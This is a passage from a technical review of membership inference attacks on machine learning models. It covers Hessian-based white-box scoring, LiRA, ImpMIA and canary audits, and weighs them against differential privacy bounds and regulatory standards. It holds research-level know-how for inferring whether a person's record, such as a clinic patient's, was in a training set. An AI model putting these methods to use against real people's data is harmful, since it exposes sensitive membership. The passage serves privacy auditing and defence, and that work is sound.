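| (0.55, 0) | 0.30 | 1.20 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| (0.45, 1) | 1.20 | 0.30 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The exponential distribution depends on the weighted distances, so neither target gives any evidence about whether z was a member. Stochastic gradient descent depends mainly on the plain distances, so the first target suggests that z was not a member and the second suggests that it was. An attacker who sees only the loss on z cannot tell the two targets apart.

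### The optimal score

For a fixed set of other members, let θ₀ be the minimum without z and θ₁ the minimum with it. If adding z changes neither the Hessian nor L*, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

(b / 2L*) × [ (‖θ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ − θ₁‖²)/η + ℓ(θ, z)/n ]

The attacker can estimate both distances without retraining. Let g be the gradient of the loss on z at θ, and v = H⁻¹g. Adding z moves the minimum by −v/n. Let u = θ − θ₀, which the attacker gets by multiplying H⁻¹ by the gradient of the other members' loss. Expanding the squares gives

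(b / 2nL*) × [ ℓ(θ, z) − (‖v‖²/n + 2u·v)/η ]

The term ‖v‖²/n is the size of z's influence on the parameters, and 2u·v measures how well that influence aligns with the combined influence of the other records.

MATT, which beat a global loss threshold in logistic regression, used a similar alignment, −(θ − θ₀)·g. H cancelled in MATT's derivation, leaving a quantity close to a difference in losses. It doesn't cancel here, so the score contains information that the loss on z does not.

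At the minimum of the training loss, the members' gradients sum to zero. An attacker who knows every other member can therefore use the score to check whether those members' gradients cancel on their own or only after adding the gradient of z. If training stopped exactly at the minimum, the influence and alignment terms would sum to −‖v‖²/n for a member and +‖v‖²/n for a non-member, so records with a large influence are the easiest to detect.

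### Why the loss has a plus sign

The formula adds the loss to correct for the finite step size, not because a high loss suggests membership. The parameters spread slightly further in steep directions than in flat ones, and the distance terms do not include this effect.

With one parameter, the squared distance from the minimum is 2(L − L*)/h. Substituting this into the logarithm of the density gives

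(b / 2L*) × (1 − 2/(ηh)) × (L − L*)

plus a constant. Training is stable only if ηh is below 2, so the middle factor is negative. With η = 0.01 and h = 10 it is 1 − 20 = −19. The distance term outweighs the correction, and a lower loss is still evidence of membership.

Suri and colleagues extend this argument to many parameters by assuming that one value of h can represent all directions, with or without z. They acknowledge that this step is not rigorous. It fails in the example above because two targets with the same loss on z give opposite evidence.

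### The Inverse Hessian Attack

The Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA) scores each record with the expression in square brackets in this formula, plus terms for momentum and for the penalty on large parameters. It requires the target's parameters, its training settings and every other training record, but no shadow models.

Suri and colleagues tested it on three small models. The first was a network with a hidden layer of 32 units, trained on a larger set of shopping records than earlier studies had used. The second was a logistic regression that separated odd from even MNIST digits, and the third was a network with six hidden units that classified clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. LiRA used 127 reference models for each target.

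| Data | AUC: loss | AUC: LiRA | AUC: IHA | TPR at 0.1% FPR: loss | LiRA | IHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.531 | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.00% | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.09% | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.507 | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.10% | 0.63% | 0.89% |

IHA clearly outperforms LiRA only on the shopping records, where it finds almost eight times as many members at the low false-positive rate. Its AUC lead on Fashion-MNIST is smaller than the variation between target models. LiRA does better on the MNIST task, which is awkward for the theory because Suri and colleagues trained that model with a squared-error loss to fit their quadratic assumption.

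An older white-box attack, which scores each record by its influence on its own loss, did no better than the plain loss on any dataset, so white-box access evidently helps only if the attack uses it well.

To find out which parts of IHA's score matter, Suri and colleagues removed them in turn, using a smaller version of the shopping data.

| Terms in the score | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
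| Influence | 0.591 | 0.09% |
| Alignment | 0.704 | 0.70% |
| Influence and alignment | 0.779 | 16.65% |
| Influence, alignment and loss | 0.791 | 19.00% |
| All terms | 0.791 | 19.09% |

Most of the attack's power comes from combining influence and alignment, and the loss adds only 0.012 to the AUC. A non-member with a large influence can have a strongly negative alignment by chance and so look like a member. Subtracting the influence corrects for this.

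### Parameters or knowledge of the other records?

Suri and colleagues tested whether IHA's advantage comes from the parameters or from knowing all the other members. They compared it with the idealized Attack L of 2021, which also relies on knowing them but uses only the loss. For each of 1,000 records, they trained 100 models on the other members. Attack L had an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for IHA. They concluded that IHA's advantage comes mainly from the parameters.

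The control is weaker than it appears from these two figures. LiRA scored 0.767 in the same comparison without knowing the other members. An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge, so the best loss-based attack with that knowledge must do at least as well as LiRA. IHA's lead over that best attack is therefore at most 0.024 (0.048 using LiRA's AUC of 0.743 from the full test). A version of LiRA that used the extra knowledge scored only 0.633, so these loss-based attacks were evidently far from optimal.

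IHA also found no more members than Attack L at the two false-positive rates (FPRs) that Suri and colleagues reported for the 1,000 records. At an FPR of about 5%, IHA found 23.0% of members and Attack L found 23.4%. At about 30%, IHA found 64.0% and Attack L found 66.8%. IHA's advantage could be much larger at an FPR of 0.1%, but the control was too small to measure it.

The better evidence that the parameters add new information is that the two attacks often flagged different members. At the 30% rate, both attacks flagged the same 40% of members, about the overlap expected by chance. Between them, they flagged 91% of members, but also 47% of non-members.

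An outside attacker could seldom use IHA. When IHA was given only a random 90% of the other members, its AUC on the smaller shopping dataset fell from 0.791 to 0.733, slightly below LiRA's. Its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 19.1% to 4.2%, and to 1.6% with 80%. The gradient interpretation explains this sensitivity. The attack looks for one record's contribution to a sum, and the error from estimating the rest of the sum can easily exceed that contribution.

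Suri and colleagues therefore present IHA as a tool for developers who want to check their own models. Developers already have the parameters and the training data, and IHA would not require them to reserve any data for reference models. The obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has about 500 million entries for the shopping network's roughly 22,500 parameters. An iterative method avoids storing the matrix and gives almost the same results, but it took 85 seconds per record.

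Scaling up also reduced accuracy. Against a four-layer network on the smaller shopping dataset, IHA had an AUC of 0.691 and LiRA 0.843. This was partly due to a constant that IHA adds to the Hessian's eigenvalues (the curvatures of the loss in different directions), some of which are too close to zero to invert. Raising the constant from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the AUC to 0.768. An auditor would have to choose the constant before knowing the answer, and Suri and colleagues have no rule for choosing it.

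### What survives of the 2019 theorem

Theorem 1, the general formula, does not use the exponential distribution, so it still holds. Theorem 2 also holds for training procedures that sample from that distribution. For ordinary training, Theorem 2 is an approximation, and nobody has worked out how large its error is for a realistic network.

The replacement is also an approximation. It assumes that individual training records have nearly the same loss as the average, whereas membership attacks exploit large differences between records. It breaks down if L* is zero, because the batch noise then vanishes, and L* is often close to zero for large networks. It also assumes that adding z leaves the Hessian and the lowest achievable loss unchanged. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold for large training sets as long as z is not an outlier, but outliers are usually the records most at risk.

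They conclude that optimal membership inference requires white-box access. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) adds that the attacker must also know every other training record. IHA requires that knowledge, but optimal inference doesn't, because the optimal score averages over the other records when the attacker doesn't know them.

If its assumptions hold, the argument shows that the loss on z is not enough, but it does not show that white-box access is always necessary. An attacker who can query the target on other inputs may learn far more. In a logistic regression on MNIST digits, each output probability gives one linear equation in the model's 785 parameters, so 785 well-chosen queries reveal them all and make black-box access equivalent to white-box access. This kind of reconstruction is much harder for large networks, and Suri and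 colleagues leave open how far the best black-box attack falls short of the best white-box one.

Even under the exponential distribution, the loss on z is not always sufficient. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* extends the 2019 theorem to graph neural networks, where the optimal score also includes how much z changes the loss on the nodes linked to it. An attacker can still calculate this from the model's outputs. The paper describes the 2019 assumptions as mild and builds on them.

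### White-box tests in 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* holds that white-box attacks bring marginal gains at best, and cites earlier findings that the final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership. An October 2026 test by Fu, Li and Wang, in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, supports this for one kind of white-box attack. On a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, RMIA guessed membership correctly 87.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% and 89.0% for two white-box attacks.

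Those two attacks could hardly have gained much from white-box access. They used only the probability of the correct label and the size of the gradient in the network's last layer. That size is the length of the vector of prediction errors multiplied by the length of the vector that enters the layer. Anyone can compute the first factor from the outputs and the label, so only the second requires white-box access. The test therefore provides little evidence about attacks that use the whole network.

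*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) does use the whole network, but relies on a different theory. Once certain networks classify all their training data correctly, further training brings their parameters close to a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training record. Each is the gradient of that record's margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The attacker takes a pool of candidate records that includes the training set, calculates their gradients, and solves for the weights that best reproduce the target's parameters. A large weight suggests that the record was in the training set.

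The table compares the TPR of this attack and LiRA at an FPR of 0.01% on CINIC-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

| What the attacker does not know | ImpMIA | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant is missing | 3.67% | 7.59% |
| The target's training settings | 3.67% | 5.81% |
| Which candidates come from a different source | 3.28% | 3.73% |
| What share of the candidates are members | 5.19% | 5.70% |
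| All three | 5.32% | 2.27% |

LiRA finds twice as many members as ImpMIA when the attacker can imitate the target's training, and it still does better when any one of three pieces of knowledge is missing. ImpMIA does better when all three are missing, including on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It trains no reference models, so its accuracy doesn't depend on imitating the target well. White-box access can thus compensate for not knowing how the developer trained the model. Testing whether it would also add anything to a well-calibrated loss would require an attack that combined the two.

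Access to the parameters has a clearer advantage when the attacker sees the model both before and after an update. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) compares the actual change in the parameters with the change expected without z. If the difference points in the direction that training on z would move the parameters, z was probably in the update. The corresponding black-box attack measures how much the loss on z fell between the two versions. The 2019 theorem doesn't cover this case because it concerns a single finished model.

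Michel and colleagues tested both attacks on a simple linear classifier for Fashion-MNIST, trained with differential privacy. They converted the error rates into a lower bound on ε, so a higher bound means the attack exposed more leakage. The white-box attack, which uses the parameters, gave a higher bound than the black-box attack, which uses the losses, at all four privacy levels tested. But the white-box attacker also had 1,000 reference records for estimating typical gradients, which the black-box attacker did not use. They also chose as the target the record with the most unusual gradient among 1,000 candidates, to maximize the power of the white-box test.

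## What a successful attack shows about privacy leakage

Suppose that, in a test of the clinic's dosage model, a loss threshold separates members from non-members better than chance. Someone could draw three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the model's outputs depend on who was in the training set, that an attacker could identify particular patients, and that patients may come to harm.

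Dependence is the easiest to establish. The TPR must exceed the FPR by more than sampling error. The members and non-members must also come from the same population, since otherwise the attack may just be detecting a difference between two kinds of data. A small advantage is enough if the test is large. With 25,000 records in each group, an advantage of 0.02 is more than four standard errors above zero.

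To identify members, an attacker must be right about most of the records they label as members, using a threshold chosen without access to the true membership labels. On CIFAR-10, the global loss threshold showed that loss was related to membership, but it did not reliably identify members, because only about half of the images ranked most likely to be members actually were.

The harm from a successful attack depends on facts outside the model: whether membership is sensitive, whether someone with a motive has the record, and whether learning that it was in the training set would tell them anything new.

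A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that one attacker, using one method, did not find a leak. Ruling out all attacks requires a proof about the training procedure, and differential privacy is the standard way to get one.

### What differential privacy rules out

Yeom and colleagues prove that no attack on an ε-differentially private model can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. Take two training sets that differ only in that one contains record z and the other has a different record in its place. The probability that the attacker answers "member" for z can differ between the two resulting models by a factor of at most e^ε. Averaging over records and training sets gives

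TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

and subtracting the FPR from both sides gives

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) × FPR ≤ e^ε − 1

At ε = 1 the bound is 1.72, which is no restriction at all, since an advantage can never exceed 1. The last step is wasteful because it replaces the FPR by 1. A tighter bound comes from applying the guarantee to the answer "non-member" as well:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR)

Every attack must satisfy both inequalities. The advantage is largest when both hold with equality, which happens at an FPR of 1/(1 + e^ε) and a TPR of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Therefore

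advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 this is 0.46, from a TPR of 73% and an FPR of 27%.

Sablayrolles and colleagues bound the membership probability instead. Differential privacy limits the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in their Theorem 1 to at most ε, so

P(m = 1 | θ, z) ≤ σ(ε + ln(λ/(1 − λ))) ≤ λ + ε/4

The second step holds because the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds one quarter. For ε = 1 and λ = 0.5, the sigmoid bounds the membership probability at 0.73 and the simpler formula bounds it at 0.75. The simpler bound is much looser when members are rare. At λ = 0.01, it is 0.26, while the sigmoid bound is 0.027.

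| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, e^ε − 1 | 0.11 | 1.72 | 53.6 |
| Advantage, tighter form | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Membership probability at λ = 0.5, λ + ε/4 | 0.525 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Membership probability at λ = 0.5, sigmoid | 0.525 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Membership probability at λ = 0.01, sigmoid | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.36 |
| Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 5.5% |

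These limits hold even for an attacker who has the model's parameters and knows every other training record. Sablayrolles and colleagues suggest that ε = 0.01 would be enough for membership privacy, since the membership probability could then rise by at most 0.0025.

They also propose a weaker guarantee, for attackers who do not know the other members. For all but a share δ of the possible sets of other members, the target's loss on z must be no more than a set margin below the average loss of the OUT models. Since τ(z) never exceeds that average, the membership probability is at most λ + margin/(4T) + δ. With a margin of 0.1, T = 1 and δ = 0.01, the probability can rise at most 0.035 above λ. But this bound depends on the exponential distribution and on the temperature T, which nobody knows for ordinary training. At T = 0.1, the same margin would allow a rise of 0.26.

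The inequality TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR can also test a claimed guarantee, because an attack's measured rates give a lower bound on ε. On CIFAR-10, LiRA had a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, a ratio of 84. The natural logarithm of 84 is 4.4, so if those rates are accurate, that training procedure cannot satisfy differential privacy with any ε below 4.4. An attack that does no better than chance gives a lower bound of zero, which is compatible with every value of ε.

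### How the prior changes precision

Being flagged by an attack multiplies a person's odds of membership by TPR/FPR, averaged over everyone flagged. For LiRA on CIFAR-10, this factor is 84 regardless of the prior, but precision varies greatly with the prior.

| Prior | Odds before the attack | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 99% |
| 10% | 1:9 | 90% |
| 1% | 1:99 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 1:999 | 8% |

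A precision of 95% means odds of 19:1 that a record flagged as a member is one. To reach that precision, TPR/FPR must be at least 171 with a prior of 10%, and at least 1,881 with a prior of 1%. An attack with an FPR of 0.1% cannot reach 1,881, because its ratio would be only 1,000 even if it found every member.

The correct prior depends on what the attacker already knows. If an insurer tests everyone in a city against the clinic's model, the prior for each person is very low. If the insurer knows that a particular customer travels to that clinic every month, the prior for that customer may be well above one half. Precision is an average over everyone the attack flags, and the evidence about one record can be much stronger than that average, as it was for the half-hidden cat.

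### Attacking better-trained models

Most published tests attack models that overfit, choose the threshold in hindsight and assume that half of the records are members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* changes all three conditions. It trains 256 models for each combination of dataset and training recipe, and each model serves in turn as the target, with the others as shadow models.

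The baseline recipe follows the 2021 LiRA experiments. A second recipe reduces overfitting with more varied data augmentation, stronger penalties on large parameters, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A third adds transfer learning, in which the developer briefly fine-tunes a network already trained on ImageNet on the new data. The loss ratio in the table is the average test loss divided by the average training loss. The TPR comes from the better of two versions of LiRA, one with a separate variance for each example and one with a shared variance.

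| Data and recipe | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs, baseline | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
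| Traffic signs, transfer learning | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Shopping records, baseline | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Shopping records, less overfitting | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

The reductions are large, though smaller than the paper's headline figures. The paper reports a twentyfold drop on CIFAR-10 with transfer learning for the version of the attack with separate variances, but the drop would be twelvefold for an attacker who switched to the shared variance. The second recipe also lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on the shopping data, although the paper describes the protection as causing no loss of accuracy. The transfer learning figures don't measure leakage about the pictures used in the original training.

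For the test of precision, the intended FPR was 0.001%. With 25,000 non-members that is a quarter of one picture, so a threshold chosen in hindsight allows no false positives, and its precision is 100% by construction. With the median of the shadow models' thresholds instead, the paper reports these precisions for CIFAR-10:

| Recipe | Separate variances: prior 50% | 10% | 1% | Shared variance: prior 10% | 1% |
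|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Less overfitting | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| Transfer learning | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% | 83.5% | 59.3% |

Each figure is an average over 256 targets, which hides how much the results of the attack with separate variances varied between targets. On the less overfitted networks, its FPR averaged 0.033% with a standard deviation of 0.466%, because the threshold failed badly on a few targets. Pooling the accusations against all the targets at a prior of 10% gives a precision of only about 43% with separate variances, compared with 97% with a shared variance. Setting the threshold in advance is therefore a serious problem for LiRA with separate variances but a mild one with a shared variance.

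An outsider can set the threshold without shadow models, as Attack P and the quantile-regression attack do, by querying the target with records known to be non-members. This takes a few thousand such records at an FPR of 0.1% but would take well over 100,000 at 0.001%, so the paper's claim that shadow models are the only realistic option for an outsider holds only at the strictest thresholds.

The researchers also repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds. At the intended FPR of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 pictures in at least one run, but only 367 of them (7.6%) in all 12. Any two runs shared about half of the pictures that either flagged. The ranking of pictures by how far LiRA separated their IN and OUT models was steadier, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between runs. Most pictures that dropped out of the top 1% fell only just below it.

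Agreement across all twelve runs is a strict test, since a picture that each run flags with probability 80% has only a 7% chance of being flagged by all of them. The instability matters to a developer who wants a fixed list of vulnerable records to remove before retraining, but much less to a patient whose record was used to train a model already in use. Retraining might have protected that patient, but it didn't happen. The paper notes that instability between runs does not mean a deployed model is safe.

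### The argument that the threat is weak

Jebreel and colleagues draw a broader conclusion in their review, which three of the re-test's four authors wrote. They examined 61 attack-dataset pairs from 13 influential papers and required an attack to meet four conditions simultaneously to count as effective.

| Condition | Requirement | Met by |
|---|---|---|
| The target is not overfitted | Accuracy gap of at most 10 percentage points | 10 of the 37 pairings with enough information |
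| The target is competitive | Test accuracy within 5% of the best known | 12 of the 50 pairings with enough information |
| The attack is reliable | Precision of at least 95% at a prior of 10%, with an FPR near zero | 16 of 61 pairings |
| The attack is affordable | At most one extra model, and limits on queries and complexity | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four criteria on any dataset. Two attacks on MNIST came closest. The attack by Long and colleagues failed only on computation, because it needed 50 extra models, and the one by Watson and colleagues failed only on reliability.

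This is good evidence that researchers have mostly attacked unrepresentative models. It is weaker evidence that the attacks would fail on representative ones, because attacking an overfitted network doesn't test that. The re-test does so directly, and LiRA still identified some members with high precision. The condition on computation is also strict for small models. A motivated attacker could spend the day or so it takes to train 256 CIFAR-10 networks, though training 256 large models would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

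Jebreel and colleagues add a condition on the data that leads to what they call the membership paradox. Suppose the attacker knows some of a person's attributes and wants to learn a confidential one. If the training data are only a sample of the population, someone else with the same known attributes may be the real member, so the person can plausibly deny any inference. If the data cover the whole population, everyone is a member, so the membership attack reveals nothing new. Even then, the attacker learns the confidential attribute for certain only if all records that match the known attributes have the same value for it.

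The paradox is persuasive for data such as a census, but not for the HIV clinic, where membership itself is the secret. The clinic's data may cover all its patients without an outsider knowing who they are. An attacker who holds a patient's complete record, as the membership game assumes, is also unlikely to confuse it with someone else's. For cases like this, Jebreel and colleagues' remaining objection is that attackers seldom hold a complete record and seldom get a certain answer.

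However, an uncertain inference can still cause harm, since an insurer does not need 95% confidence to refuse a customer or charge more. Raising the estimated probability that someone has HIV from 1% to 46% would be enough for many purposes, even though more than half of the people refused would not have it. The review concedes that uncertain answers can give leads for further investigation, but concludes that membership attacks are weak threats, that differential privacy does not justify the loss of accuracy, and that regulators might relax their requirements. It recommends changing the training data instead, for example by training on a sample or replacing unusual values with synthetic ones.

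### The most exposed record

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that population-wide figures understate the risk, because a person whose record leaks gains nothing from other people's records being safe.

Their extreme example is a procedure they call "name and shame", which outputs 1 if one particular person is in the training data and 0 otherwise. It exposes that person completely and no one else. In a test with 25,000 members, identifying this person raises the TPR by only 0.004 percentage points, and the increase would be even smaller with more members, so the procedure would pass any ordinary evaluation.

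A milder version of this occurs in real data. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 networks, each trained on a random half of the images, to measure LiRA's success on each image. They set each image's threshold so that LiRA would wrongly identify it as a training image for at most 0.1% of the networks trained without it. The TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was about 4% across the whole population and 99.9% for the most exposed image. In terms of differential privacy, these rates imply an ε of at least 3.7 and at least 6.9, respectively. The most exposed images included people labelled "truck", a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings.

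Training 20,000 networks is impractical for a routine check, so Aerni and colleagues plant 500 canaries, records designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones, and measure the attack on those alone. For an ordinary classifier, images with random wrong labels work well as canaries, because a network can learn each label only by memorizing it. With 64 networks, the canaries gave nearly the same result as the most exposed image. Testing the 500 most exposed real images would have given a TPR of only 63%, because vulnerability falls off quickly after the first few.

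They used this method on five defences, all with at least 88% test accuracy, and found TPRs from 2 to more than 50 times as high as in a standard evaluation. Three of the cases show different ways an attack can fail against a model that leaks.

- HAMP scrambles the reported probabilities while keeping the order of the classes. LiRA found only 2.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. An attack that used just the predicted labels on altered copies of each image found almost three times as many.
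- Data-free distillation trains the released model on synthetic images only, with labels from a private model. It looked like the most private of the five on average, but LiRA found 72.2% of the mislabelled canaries.
- SELENA labels each training image using only models that did not train on it. Its designers proved that this leaks nothing if the attacker queries the labelling models about that image alone. But a near-duplicate in the training data can carry the information across. For mislabelled images with a duplicate that was itself a member half the time, the TPR was 52.7%.

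A version of DP-SGD, the noisy training method, did better than all five defences. Its ε was above 3,000, too large to give a useful guarantee, but the best of the five leaked ten times as much on the canaries at slightly lower accuracy. A useless bound, like a failed attack, therefore doesn't establish how much a model leaks.

The re-test's lower TPRs also describe the population as a whole, so they don't establish the worst case, but its repeated runs provide a hint. The researchers counted the pictures that LiRA flagged in at least 64 of the 128 networks trained on them and in none of the 128 trained without them. They found 401 such pictures across the twelve runs, but none qualified in every run. With only 128 OUT networks, zero false alarms cannot establish an FPR as low as 0.1% for any one picture. Still, some pictures remained easy to recognize in networks trained to reduce overfitting.

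According to Jebreel and colleagues, NIST and the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, treat membership attacks as a possible breach of the confidentiality of training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised in a December 2024 opinion that an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The evidence a regulator may consider includes the model's resistance to membership inference and to attacks that reconstruct records.

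Under EU law, regulators should consider the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the time they take. This supports Jebreel and colleagues' insistence on attacks within a realistic attacker's means. But the law protects individuals, which supports Aerni and colleagues' focus on the most exposed record. A low average TPR from a strong attack is useful evidence for anonymity, but it is not conclusive on its own.

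### What makes a model leak more or less

The number of training examples in each class has a predictable effect. Tobaben and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a pretrained image network on several datasets and attacked it with LiRA. At a fixed FPR, the advantage followed a power law:

ln(TPR − FPR) = −β × ln S + constant

where S is the number of examples per class. The square-root rule from their simplified model corresponds to β = 0.5. It arises because one record's effect on its class average shrinks like 1/S while the random variation in that average shrinks like 1/√S. On medical images with two classes, the fitted β was between 0.48 and 0.57 for the quantiles of vulnerability they examined, but only 0.27 for the single most exposed image. Halving the advantage therefore takes about four times as much data at those quantiles and 13 times as much for the worst case.

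They also extrapolated how much data would keep LiRA's TPR within the limit for ε = 1, with a small allowance for failure. At an FPR of 10%, this takes about 160 examples per class on average but 7 million for the most exposed record. At an FPR of 0.1%, even the average case takes about 19,000. Adding data therefore protects typical people reasonably well but outliers very poorly. More classes increased leakage slightly, though less consistently.

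More parameters let a model fit individual records more closely. In linear regression, doubling the number of coefficients doubles the average leverage. In the earlier Gaussian example, doubling the number of coordinates would increase the separation between members and non-members by about 40%.

Tobaben and colleagues' formula, fitted to models with a retrained last layer, underestimated the leakage of networks trained from scratch. They suggest this may be because every parameter of such a network must be learned from the private data, or because the published attacks on those networks also queried altered copies of each picture. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine leakage. In the LiRA re-test, the pretrained network has about twice as many parameters as the one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but it leaked less.

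Overconfidence is the other main influence. Across 41 configurations in the re-test, LiRA's success generally rose with the loss ratio, which a developer can compute without running any attack. The ratio is only a rough guide, however. For example, the baseline shopping model had a lower ratio than the less overfitted CIFAR-10 model (1.7 against 1.9) but a higher TPR. When the training loss is close to zero, as with the ratio of 71, tiny changes in the loss also change the ratio a great deal.

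Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, analyse how overconfidence interacts with uncertainty. They bound the advantage by the difference between the distributions of IN and OUT outputs:

advantage ≤ √( D(OUT‖IN) + D(IN‖OUT) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between two distributions. The analysis assumes that the OUT models' average confidence equals the true probability of the label, and that IN models are more confident than OUT models. It then distinguishes uncertainty in the data, such as a blurred picture that could show either of two animals, from uncertainty due to limited training data, which makes models trained on different samples disagree.

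Suppose a label has a true probability of 0.80, and the OUT models' confidence averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the IN models average 0.88, the formula limits the advantage to 0.81. If they average only 0.84, the limit falls to 0.37. Keeping the IN average at 0.88 but raising the OUT models' standard deviation to 0.16 lowers it to 0.65, because the attacker finds it harder to tell overconfidence from ordinary variation. (The derivation uses a weak form of a standard inequality, and the full form would halve all three limits.)

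The bound also falls as the data become more uncertain, but only if the relative overconfidence stays the same. This is consistent with the finding that mislabelled and ambiguous pictures are the most exposed, because a network can be far more overconfident about them. For example, a picture of a person labelled "truck" may have a true probability of 0.01 for that label, and a network that memorizes the picture may give it 0.9, which is overconfidence by a factor of 90. A small training set makes models vary more, which hides members, but it also makes models more overconfident about the records they have seen, which exposes them. The second effect was stronger in Tobaben and colleagues' experiments, since leakage fell steadily as the number of examples grew.
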